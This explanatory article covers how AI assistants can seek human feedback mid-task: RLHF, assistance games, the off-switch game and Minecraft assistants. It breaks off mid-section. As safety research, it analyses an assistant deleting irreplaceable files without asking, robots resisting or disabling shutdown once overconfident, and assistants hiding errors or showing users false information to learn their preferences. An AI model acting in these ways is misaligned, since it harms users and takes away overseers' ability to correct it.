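# Feedback during a task: AI systems that ask people for information while they work

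## Feedback at the end of a task and feedback during it

In-task feedback is information that a person gives an AI system while it is still working, early enough to change the result of that task. For example, a user might answer a question halfway through a job, or a programmer might stop a coding assistant and point it to a different file. In most training from human feedback, people instead grade, rank, pass or fail finished answers, and developers use those judgements to improve the next version of the model. These end-of-episode labels (an episode is one complete attempt at a task) can improve only later attempts. The evaluator is the person who knows or judges what counts as a good result. During training this is often a paid annotator; once the model is in real use, it is usually the user.

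Suppose a person whose laptop is nearly full types "clean up my disk" to a large language model assistant that can run commands on the machine. The assistant finds 40 gigabytes of caches that other programs can regenerate, 15 gigabytes of old installers, and 60 gigabytes of video in a folder that nobody has opened for two years.

Suppose the AI system deletes all three and reports that it freed 115 gigabytes. The videos had no other copy. The user presses thumbs-down, which adds a rating to a dataset the developer may use to train a more careful model. The rating doesn't bring back the videos or record which of the three deletions was the mistake.

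Now suppose the assistant clears the caches and the installers, then stops and asks whether the videos exist anywhere else. The user says no, so the assistant leaves them alone, having freed 55 gigabytes without losing anything. The user knew this in both versions, and the only difference is when they told the assistant. Asking did, however, require someone to be at the keyboard to read the question and reply.

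*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts human feedback by whether it comes before, during or after the task. It lists "No impact on completed task" as a drawback of feedback after the task, and the lack of disruption as a benefit. Feedback during the task lets the system adapt, but it requires timely notifications and a responsive interface.

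### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, is the best-known way to improve a model using end-of-episode labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents as standard a recipe that goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The recipe starts with a model that already follows instructions and then proceeds in four steps.

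1. Sample answers. The model writes two or more replies $y$ to the same prompt $x$.
2. Collect comparisons. An annotator reads the replies and marks the better one. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT.
3. Fit a reward model. A second network learns to give each reply a number $r(x,y)$ that agrees with the annotators' choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a gap of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time.
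4. Train the policy. The policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to replies. Reinforcement learning shifts it towards replies with high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has drifted from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs.

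RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Like the human judge in RLHF, the program labels the finished solution at the end of the episode.

### Why a grade on one reply discourages questions

The difficulty is that an episode in standard RLHF consists of one prompt and one reply, as Lambert explains, and the reply doesn't affect the next prompt. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of one-step problem a bandit. A clarifying question helps one message later, when the model can use the answer in its next reply. The episode ends before then, so any credit the question receives must come from the annotator's guess about how the conversation would have continued.

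Longer conversations help less than one might expect, because annotators normally state a preference only at the final prompt, between two replies that follow the same earlier messages. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, conclude that aiming for highly rated single replies discourages an assistant from asking questions or hedging. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, add that good single replies may not add up to a good result. For example, a model may write a good introduction to an article and a good list of conclusions that do not belong together.

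In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue that annotators struggle to judge how useful a clarifying question will be and tend to prefer complete but presumptuous answers. Their running example is a query containing the word "football", which GPT-4 and Gemini each answered using only one meaning of the word.

If ten people with full disks type the request and six of them want their old videos deleted, a reply that deletes the videos serves only those six. Asking a question first and then acting on the answer can serve all ten, but an annotator who sees only the question sees that no space has been freed yet.

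Zhang and colleagues therefore assigned preferences only after simulating the rest of the conversation. They took search queries for which human annotators had recorded several valid answers and created one simulated user per answer. Each simulated user replied to the model's question, the model then answered the query, and the question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. If asking and answering directly scored the same, they preferred the direct answer, so that the model would not learn to ask unnecessarily. Across three small base models, training on these labels raised F1 (a score that penalises both missing and wrong answers) by 4–5% over training on ordinary preference labels, and improved the accuracy of decisions on whether to ask by about 3%. These gains are modest and come from simulated users and factual questions with answers of a few words. They are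 consistent with the explanation that grading single replies discourages models from asking questions, which Zhang and colleagues offer as speculation about commercial models.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked at the effect of preference training. They gave language models the opening of real conversations and had them write the next message as the teacher, emotional supporter or fundraiser. In the emotional-support conversations, requests for clarification appeared in about 3% of the human supporters' messages and none of GPT-3.5's. Shaikh and colleagues then compared an open model, Mistral, before and after preference training. Follow-up questions, which invite the other person to say more, fell from 20% of messages to 16%. Requests for clarification were below 1% in both versions, too rare for the comparison to show much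 about how preference training affects them.

Those models are old, but Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that instruction-tuned models still often commit to one reading of an underspecified query and give confidently wrong answers.

The formulas allow a model to ask questions, and if annotators reliably gave good questions high marks, the reward model would learn to do the same. The more common solution is to judge a longer stretch of conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) develops training methods that use preferences between two full conversations. These preferences are still end-of-episode labels, but the episode can now include a question and its answer, so a model can ask during a task and learn from the grade at the end. Because that grade does not show which message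 earned it, some methods assign turn-level credit, a reward for one message or question.

### Active learning

Active learning, an older machine learning technique for deciding what to ask people, is easy to confuse with in-task feedback. *CoAct*, a 2026 paper on preference learning, describes the active learning loop for language models. In each round, the current model writes several replies to each instruction in a batch. A scoring rule picks a limited number of pairs of replies, an annotator labels them, and training on the enlarged set of labels updates the model.

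The scoring rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs whose rewards are nearly tied. The intuition comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the annotator will choose reply A with probability $p$, the variance of the choice is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a tie and below 0.05 when A is a 95% favourite. A label gives the reward model little information when the choice is easy to predict. Human annotation is expensive, especially in expert fields, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) aims to reduce the number of labels that training needs in this way.

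All of this happens between tasks. For example, an active-learning system might choose two finished clean-ups of somebody's disk and ask an annotator to compare them, without contacting the disk's owner. The term "active learning" is not always used this way, however. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses it for a robot that learns what its human partner wants while the two act together, which is in-task feedback.

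### Forms of in-task feedback

A person can step into an unfinished task in several ways.

| Form | Who starts it | When | In the disk task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The assistant | Before it commits to an action | "Do these videos exist anywhere else?" |
| Choice between options | The assistant | Once it has worked out the alternatives | Delete the videos, compress them, or move them to another drive |
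| Approval request | The assistant | Just before one particular action | "Delete this 60-gigabyte folder?" |
| Draft for revision | The assistant | After part of the work, before the result is final | A list of files to delete, which the user edits |
| Correction | The person | After a wrong action | "Put the installers back" |

Whether the agent or the person starts the exchange matters to engineers as well as users. *BMW Agents* (2024) describes a framework for automating work with several cooperating agents. It distinguishes "intentional" feedback, which an agent requests, from "incidental" feedback, which a person watching the work sends without being asked. The system may have to pause after a request until someone replies. To accept incidental feedback, it needs a separate way to receive messages, which the agent then gets as an additional observation at its next step.

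The assistant also learns more from some forms of feedback than from others. When it requests approval, the user accepts or rejects a plan it has already made, and a rejection alone doesn't tell it what to do instead. Comments on a draft, called revision feedback, can tell it that, but the user has to read the draft. A choice between options resembles the comparison in step 2 of RLHF, except that the user's choice decides what happens to this disk. A correction can take very little effort and still give the assistant a lot of information. In one building task that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, the assistant had made the walls of a house too tall. The human player broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. But a correction comes after the action, so it saves the task only if somebody can undo the damage. The user can download a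 deleted installer again but may not be able to replace the videos.

### The assistance game

Standard RLHF places the person outside the task, as a source of grades. An assistance game puts the person inside it, as a second player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the idea its best-known formal statement under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the notation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the game consists of:

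- a set of states $S$, such as the files on the disk together with the conversation so far;
- two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the assistant (the R stands for robot);
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, one of which, the hidden goal $\theta$, is what this person wants;
- a starting distribution $p(s_1,\theta)$ over first states and goals, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
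- a shared reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players receive at every step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The human chooses actions with a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, which depends on the goal. The assistant has a policy $\pi_R(a^R_t \mid h_t)$, where the history $h_t$ contains all states and actions up to that moment. It contains no $\theta$. Write $r_t$ for the shared reward at step $t$. Both policies together should maximise its expected total over the $T$ steps of the task, with later steps discounted:

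$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\,]$$

The assistant gets a high reward only if it serves a goal it cannot see, so it can be worth using a step to learn about that goal. The value of information is the expected gain in reward from acting after an answer instead of acting now.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to conversation. The players take turns, and their messages count as actions: requests, questions, answers, assistant actions in words, corrections, and messages that end the exchange. The reward is a payoff for how well the final state meets the goal, minus the burden on the user along the way.

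Since the assistant cannot observe $\theta$, it works with a belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible goals. In the disk example, suppose it starts at 60% for "the user wants the videos gone" and 40% for "the user wants to keep them", and asks whether another copy exists. To learn from the answer, it needs a user model, an assumption about how a person with each goal would act or reply. Suppose it expects a "no" from 20% of the people who want the videos gone and from 90% of those who want to keep them. If the user answers "no", multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "gone" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "keep", so the belief in "keep" rises from 40% to 0.36 / (0.12 + 0.36) = 75%. With a user model in which everybody answers at random, the same "no" would leave the belief unchanged. A wrong user model can even move the belief in the wrong direction.

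A simulated user is a program that stands in for the person during training or testing, usually a language model that the researchers have told the hidden goal. It is distinct from the assistant's internal user model, although a language model can serve as both. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately make the two different. Otherwise the simulated user would behave exactly as the assistant expects, which real people do not.

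Attention cost is the time, effort and interruption that a question, a draft or an approval request imposes on a person. The number of questions is only a rough measure of it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026) separates how often an agent asks from how well it asks, and adds a penalty for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking.

Systems that ask people for information while they work can be compared on three main points. The first is how training changes when a question has to be rewarded for a benefit that comes later. The second is what the system learns about a person's preferences that a grade on the finished result would not have revealed. The third is how much of that person's time and attention the system uses.

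## A cooking robot that asks mid-recipe: the theory

In an assistance game, the best policy is to ask a question whenever doing so raises the expected reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues illustrated this with a pie-baking robot in their 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, and Shah explained the example again on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. Alice has asked the robot to bake her a pie, but it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her while she is at the office. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants, and finishes the pie.

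Most human cooks would do this without thinking. But reward learning, a common design for AI systems, cannot produce this plan. It uses two modules: one estimates what the person wants, by asking or watching, and the other then acts on that estimate. Alice's answer arrives mid-recipe, after the learning module has finished and the acting module has started. An assistance game uses a single policy for both learning and acting, so the robot can schedule a question like any other action, such as rolling out dough.

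### From a game to a decision problem

A two-player game is hard to solve because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Holding the human's policy fixed removes that difficulty. Suppose the robot knows, for each filling Alice might want, what she would answer and which ingredients she would pick up. It can then treat her much like the oven, as a part of the kitchen that responds with known probabilities, though hers depend on the hidden goal $\theta$.

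What remains is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one decision-maker who sees only part of the situation. The full state is the pair $(s,\theta)$. The robot sees $s$, the kitchen, and $\theta$ stays hidden and constant. Alice's policy becomes part of the rule for what happens next. If $T$ gives the probability of each next state once both have acted, then

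$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

Her actions are also evidence: after each one, the robot updates its belief from $b$ to $b'$, just as the disk assistant did after the user's answer. The best policy then satisfies

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a^R}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma\, V(s',b')\,].$$

The last term matters most because it gives a value to the robot's next belief as well as to the next state of the kitchen. Peeling apples changes $s'$, while asking Alice a question changes nothing in the kitchen but may greatly improve $b'$. The formula puts both actions on the same scale.

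In reward learning, the robot's belief about the reward stops changing once the acting module takes over, and its uncertainty then no longer affects its behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls the well-known result that an agent unable to learn more about its reward acts exactly as if its reward were the average of all the possible rewards. A robot that is undecided between apple and cherry gives both pies the same average value and bakes one of them.

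Shah and colleagues showed that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, one for communicating and one for acting. Alternating between the learning and acting modules, perhaps every ten steps, doesn't help, although people often suggested it to the researchers. The acting module still can't make plans that depend on information the learning module will get later.

Shah explains on TalkRL that an optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update all of them whenever she does something. This takes too much computation for realistic problems, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to approximate the solution when they built an assistant for Minecraft.

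### When to ask about the filling

A simple example shows how the timing of a question matters. Suppose there are only two fillings, apple and cherry, and the robot considers each equally likely to be the right one. The right pie is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The crust fails 20% of the time, leaving no pie. Each question reduces the value to Alice by 1.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected reward |
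|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 | 4 |
| Ask first, then make the crust | 0.8 × 10 − 1 | 7 |
| Make the crust, then ask if it succeeds | 0.8 × (10 − 1) | 7.2 |

Most of the gain comes from asking at all. Waiting until the crust is done before asking adds another 0.2, because the crust fails one time in five and Alice then doesn't have to answer a question.

Timing can also decide whether the robot asks. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the likelier filling. Once the crust has succeeded, guessing earns $10p$ on average and asking earns 9, so the robot should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.9. Before the crust is made, guessing earns $8p$ and asking earns 7, so the threshold is 0.875. A robot that is 88% sure of apple would not ask if it could only ask at the start, but it would ask after the crust succeeded.

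Even a small chance that Alice misses the later message can remove the advantage of waiting. Suppose she misses it with probability $r$, sending it reduces the plan's value by 1 whether or not she sees it, and the robot guesses if it gets no reply. The plan is then worth $7.2 - 4r$, which falls to 7 when $r$ is 5%. If Alice is about to board a plane, the robot should ask now. When baking, the robot also can't guess and let the user correct the mistake, as it could in other tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues weigh that option against asking.

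Alice could instead grade the finished pie. If the robot baked apple and she marks it wrong, the robot can work out that she wanted cherry, and the next pie is worth 8 on average instead of 4. The first pie was still worth only 4. With the three fillings of the original example, the robot still wouldn't know what to bake next after a bad mark for apple.

Combining planning with learning also limits what the robot asks about. On TalkRL, Shah imagines a new household robot that tries to learn its owner's reward function by asking when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would prefer to hide if aliens came from Mars. Each answer is a real fact about her preferences, so a module that only learns preferences has no basis for skipping any of the questions. An assistant that also plans can predict that it won't need to know where she would hide, and can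 put off asking unless that becomes relevant.

### Learning from what people do

The robot can also learn by watching Alice, without asking her questions. In another of Shah's examples, it starts with a job that is useful whatever she wants, such as loading the dishwasher. When it notices Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward-learning robot could watch her bake a whole pie and then help with the next one. The robot in Shah's example helps with the current pie and needs no extra attention from her, but it has to know enough about baking and people to interpret her actions correctly.

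So far Alice's policy has been fixed. Fern and colleagues' 2014 hidden-goal model treats the person this way, as part of the environment. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the person a player who also chooses a policy. The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they are doing the task as well as possible. But quickly making a cup of coffee while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare supplies are.

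They also give an example with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first and that the true value is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that $\theta$ is above 0.5, about 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, for a total of 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, the two items are worth 1, and the robot concludes that the preference is close to even and makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, more than 3 higher, although the human's own items are worth 0.04 less.

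Neither player is rewarded directly for teaching, but the human teaches because a better-informed robot is more helpful. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives this incentive as the reason the method is called "cooperative". In the cooking game of *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes does nothing for a turn. A cook working alone would be wasting that turn, but here picking up an ingredient would be more likely than waiting to mislead the robot about the recipe.

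Letting both policies vary makes the game harder to solve, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it can be reduced to a POMDP with $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ states, in which an imaginary coordinator chooses both policies. They also proved that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about the human's goal. However, the coordinator has to choose an action for the human under every possible goal. With five human actions and three fillings, there are 125 combinations per step, before counting the robot's actions.

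### The off-switch game

The same reasoning applies to approval requests. Researchers in AI safety care about them because a system built to pursue a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off: it can't achieve the objective once it is off. The off-switch game reduces the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the switch. If $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, the gain from waiting over the better of the two alternatives is

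$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,\pi_H(U)\,U\,] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, $\Delta$ is never negative and is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. This is because the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is above or below zero, and free information never hurts a single decision-maker who uses it well.

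The gain depends on a link between the human's decision and the value of the action. If lightning, or a person who wasn't paying attention, shut the robot down at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of −2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Real people fall somewhere between perfect judgement and lightning. To study them, the paper assumes a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

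$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi_H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The derivative measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the action. Waiting pays when the robot is very uncertain and the human responds strongly, and it stops paying when the robot has a firm opinion and the human often overrules it for no good reason. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch.

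A designer could try to make robots defer more by making them less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this and found that a robot is most useful to its customers when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the uncertainty runs out

The main objection to this theory follows from the same formula. Deferring is useful only while the robot is uncertain, and learning removes uncertainty. This does no harm if the robot becomes certain of the truth, but if it becomes certain of something false, it stops asking when it most needs to.

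In the earlier example, where the action is worth +10 or −20, the designers might have left the bad case out of the robot's prior, its starting belief. The robot would then expect +10 from either acting or waiting, so $\Delta$ would be 0 and any small drawback to waiting would make it act. If it thinks that the human presses the wrong button 5% of the time, it values waiting at 9.5 and acts at once. But the true value of acting is still −2, and the true value of waiting for the same human is 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3. More evidence can't correct the mistake, because updating multiplies the prior probability of each case, and a probability of zero stays zero.

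In a kitchen, the robot's set of possible goals may leave out a whole kind of preference. Suppose the goals cover only fillings, and Alice calls "stop" because the robot is adding sugar, which her guest can't eat. The robot can interpret this only as an objection to the filling or a mistake. If it already knows that she wants cherry, it will conclude that she made a mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a general version of this argument, which he called "the problem of fully updated deference". An AI that defers because it is uncertain treats people as a source of information about its goal. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, it has no reason to defer, even if they tell it to stop. It may also find a better source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that their robot can learn about $U$ only from the human at the switch, and that a robot with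 other ways to learn might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) illustrated the objection with small scenarios in which programmers had made errors in the robot's reward model. Carey showed that the robot could then ignore a command to shut down. He argued that obeying such a command should depend on weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works, rather than on the entire prior being correct.

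*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others, considers the opposite problem, that people give mistaken orders. A robot that acts on people's underlying preferences can do better than one that follows every order, but only by sometimes disobeying. Hadfield-Menell (2021) writes in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that if the robot's model in this setting lacks something the person cares about, the robot will always have some chance of choosing a worse action, however many orders it observes. Milli and colleagues looked for ways a robot could notice that its model was wrong, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

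The people who developed the theory have answered in several ways. The off-switch paper warns designers that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. Hadfield-Menell goes further, showing that optimising any fixed but incomplete description of someone's preferences can, under general conditions, lead to arbitrarily large losses. He proposes continuing to revise the objective while the system runs and limiting the system's side effects. He also makes a more modest claim for the games themselves. Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* describes him as treating the game as a definition of rational behaviour for a person and an AI together, though one that clearly fails to match reality in some ways. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP (2021), suggested to him that the games are useful as a method of analysis that helps designers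 notice when they have specified a goal badly, and Hadfield-Menell broadly agreed.

Shah's position is similar. He told TalkRL that the 2020 paper covered only whether the optimal assistant is what people want, not how to build one. He still thinks future AI systems should combine learning and acting in this way.

These replies narrow the claim more than they defeat the objection. Uncertainty gives an assistant a good reason to ask about something only if its model includes that thing. Even a broad prior and a lot of data may not be enough. In a discussion under another issue of the Alignment Newsletter, one commenter points out that a system can predict its observations well without using concepts such as "human" or "killed", so it may be wrong about what people want in a way that no observation exposes. As Carey's argument suggests, it seems safer to add a fixed rule that the assistant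 must ask before taking an irreversible action.

A decline in questions isn't always a warning sign, though, and an assistant that never needed fewer would be exhausting. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an algorithm for an agent that can make permanent mistakes and can consult a mentor. Under standard assumptions from online learning, both its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions grow more slowly than the time it spends working. If the number of questions grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps and only 900 more by step 1,000,000. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated game between a person and an assistant, in which the assistant sees only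 the person's actions.

This mathematics doesn't guarantee that a neural network will reason like an optimal assistant. Training searches for a network that scores well, and that network would itself have to keep track of what it doesn't know about the user. There is some evidence that this can happen. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) notes that Woodward and colleagues trained deep networks on an assistance game in 2020, and that the networks learned to seek information and answer questions.

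### Hiding information from the person being helped

So far, Alice and her robot have seen the same kitchen. In practice, each knows things the other doesn't. Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant that perfectly shares the human's goals would ever reduce what the human can see. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human more information.

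An assistant often has no need to interfere with what the human sees. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips, on a machine that keeps no logs. The installation works half the time. The human then chooses whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and earns 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant in this example therefore reveals its own failures. RLHF, by contrast, can reward a model for hiding error messages to get better ratings. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing that the human doesn't know and the human plays the best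 possible strategy.

Interference can help when the assistant knows more than the human. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which of them work with the other software on the machine. If the assistant can't send a message, its best move is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. A human who takes the shortened list at face value will pick one that works. The assistant hides some facts to convey a more useful one, and a human who knew its policy would learn more from the short list than from the full one. If the assistant can say which versions work, it doesn't need to hide anything. But reading messages takes time and effort, and people may misunderstand them, so the researchers expect the problem to matter even for assistants that can send text.

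An assistant may also have a reason to show a human false information in order to learn what they prefer. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will have to make many such choices later, so it needs to know whether this person prefers machines with graphics chips. It can alter the display so that one of the two appears to have graphics chips, then watch which one the human picks. This reveals the preference without the human having to answer a question, but it deceives them. The assistant no longer has this reason to deceive if the human can state the preference, which is a good argument for letting assistants ask openly even when each question is a nuisance.

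Human error can also make it worthwhile to hide information. Suppose someone must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page explains which setting is right and how much it matters, while a short summary says only which is right. The person chooses the better option with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the perceived difference in value. After reading the summary, they always perceive a difference of 4, so they choose correctly 98% of the time and get an average value of 3.93. After reading the manual, they are almost never wrong when the right setting is worth 7, but they are wrong 27% of the time when it is worth 1, and the average falls to 3.86. The gap is tiny and depends on this particular model of error, but the example is still a reasonable argument for short approval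 requests.

Emmons and colleagues don't call this "deception", because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, probabilities about the world. Few users know an assistant's policy, so the distinction may be less reassuring in practice. The researchers also studied a game in which the assistant helps someone choose a product by hiding some of the options. Hiding an option conveys what the assistant knows about it but keeps the human from seeing what they could have observed themselves. The assistant had a stronger incentive to hide options when it had more private information.

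### People who act so as to teach

An assistant can be so confident that a person cannot correct it within a single task, even if its prior includes the truth. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with toy blocks in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point, and each misplaced block loses 1.

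A literal robot assumes that the person ignores it and does the task well. Someone who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side. Someone who wants the L could start with either position, so the robot expects a side block from half of them. If the robot initially gives the wide shape probability $b$, seeing a side block raises that probability to $2b/(1+b)$. A probability of 20% rises only to 33%, so the robot still thinks the L is more likely, puts its block on top, and completes an L. It would also have completed an L if the person had started with a block on top. The person therefore cannot get the wide shape whenever $b$ starts below one third.

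A pragmatic robot assumes instead that the person is choosing actions with the robot's reaction in mind. Imagine a person who expects a literal robot that occasionally slips, more often when its two options seem close in value. With a starting belief of 20% in the wide shape, and one plausible level of noise, the person can expect these rewards:

| Person wants | Side block first | Top block first |
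|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

People who want the L now have a reason to start at the top, because a top block makes their goal clear to the robot. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a side block to mean the wide shape. It adds its own block at the side and gets the shape right whatever its starting belief. The person loses nothing by signaling this way, because both openings are good ways to begin an L.

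Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning about each other gives the best possible pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal carries a penalty. Their algorithm checks these conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. Many tasks won't meet them, and the evidence so far comes from this one simulated building task, without human participants. The result also assumes that the human reasons almost perfectly.

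Other researchers have doubted that robots should count on being taught, and the block example shows why. Suppose the person isn't teaching and picks either opening at random when they want an L. If people want the wide shape 20% of the time, the literal robot builds the right shape in 80% of cases and the pragmatic robot in only 60%, because it misreads half of the people who want an L. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic robot still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. Someone who wants the wide shape can at least get it. A robot that could ask "wide or L?" would not need a convention for interpreting the opening. In this example, the answer would raise the literal robot's expected reward from 1.6 to 2, so the question is worth asking if the inconvenience to the person is less than 0.4 on the same scale.

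## A Minecraft assistant that infers what its partner is building

The block-stacking robot had to tell two goals apart. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. They trained the assistant with a new algorithm, AssistanceZero, and then tested it with real players.

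The assistant cannot ask questions in words because it has no way to send or receive messages. It learns about the house only by watching its partner place blocks and correct mistakes.

### The building game

The game takes place on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. At every step, each player can do nothing, move one cell, place a block or break one. That makes more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are impossible at any given moment because the target cell is out of reach or empty.

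The hidden goal $\theta$ is a complete plan of the house, with a block type for every cell. Only the human sees it. The plans come from an older dataset of houses that people had built in Minecraft, and the researchers kept the test houses separate from the training houses. Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current state $s$ into the finished house. If a step changes the state to $s'$, both players receive

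$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta).$$

A correct block earns both of them 1 point, and a block in a cell that should be empty costs both of them 1.

The assistant can dig the foundation with very little information about the house, but it needs precise details to add the decorations. It can start with work that suits many goals, like the robot that makes the crust before learning what the filling will be.

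### Why ordinary reinforcement learning does almost nothing

A game of this size is far too large to solve exactly, even with the human's policy fixed. Emmons and colleagues point out that finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard when both can vary and each player sees only part of the situation. This means that no algorithm can solve every such game in a reasonable time as the games grow.

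Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO plays many episodes with the current policy and makes an action more likely if more reward followed it than expected. It easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but the standard version gave its partner no help when the plan was hidden.

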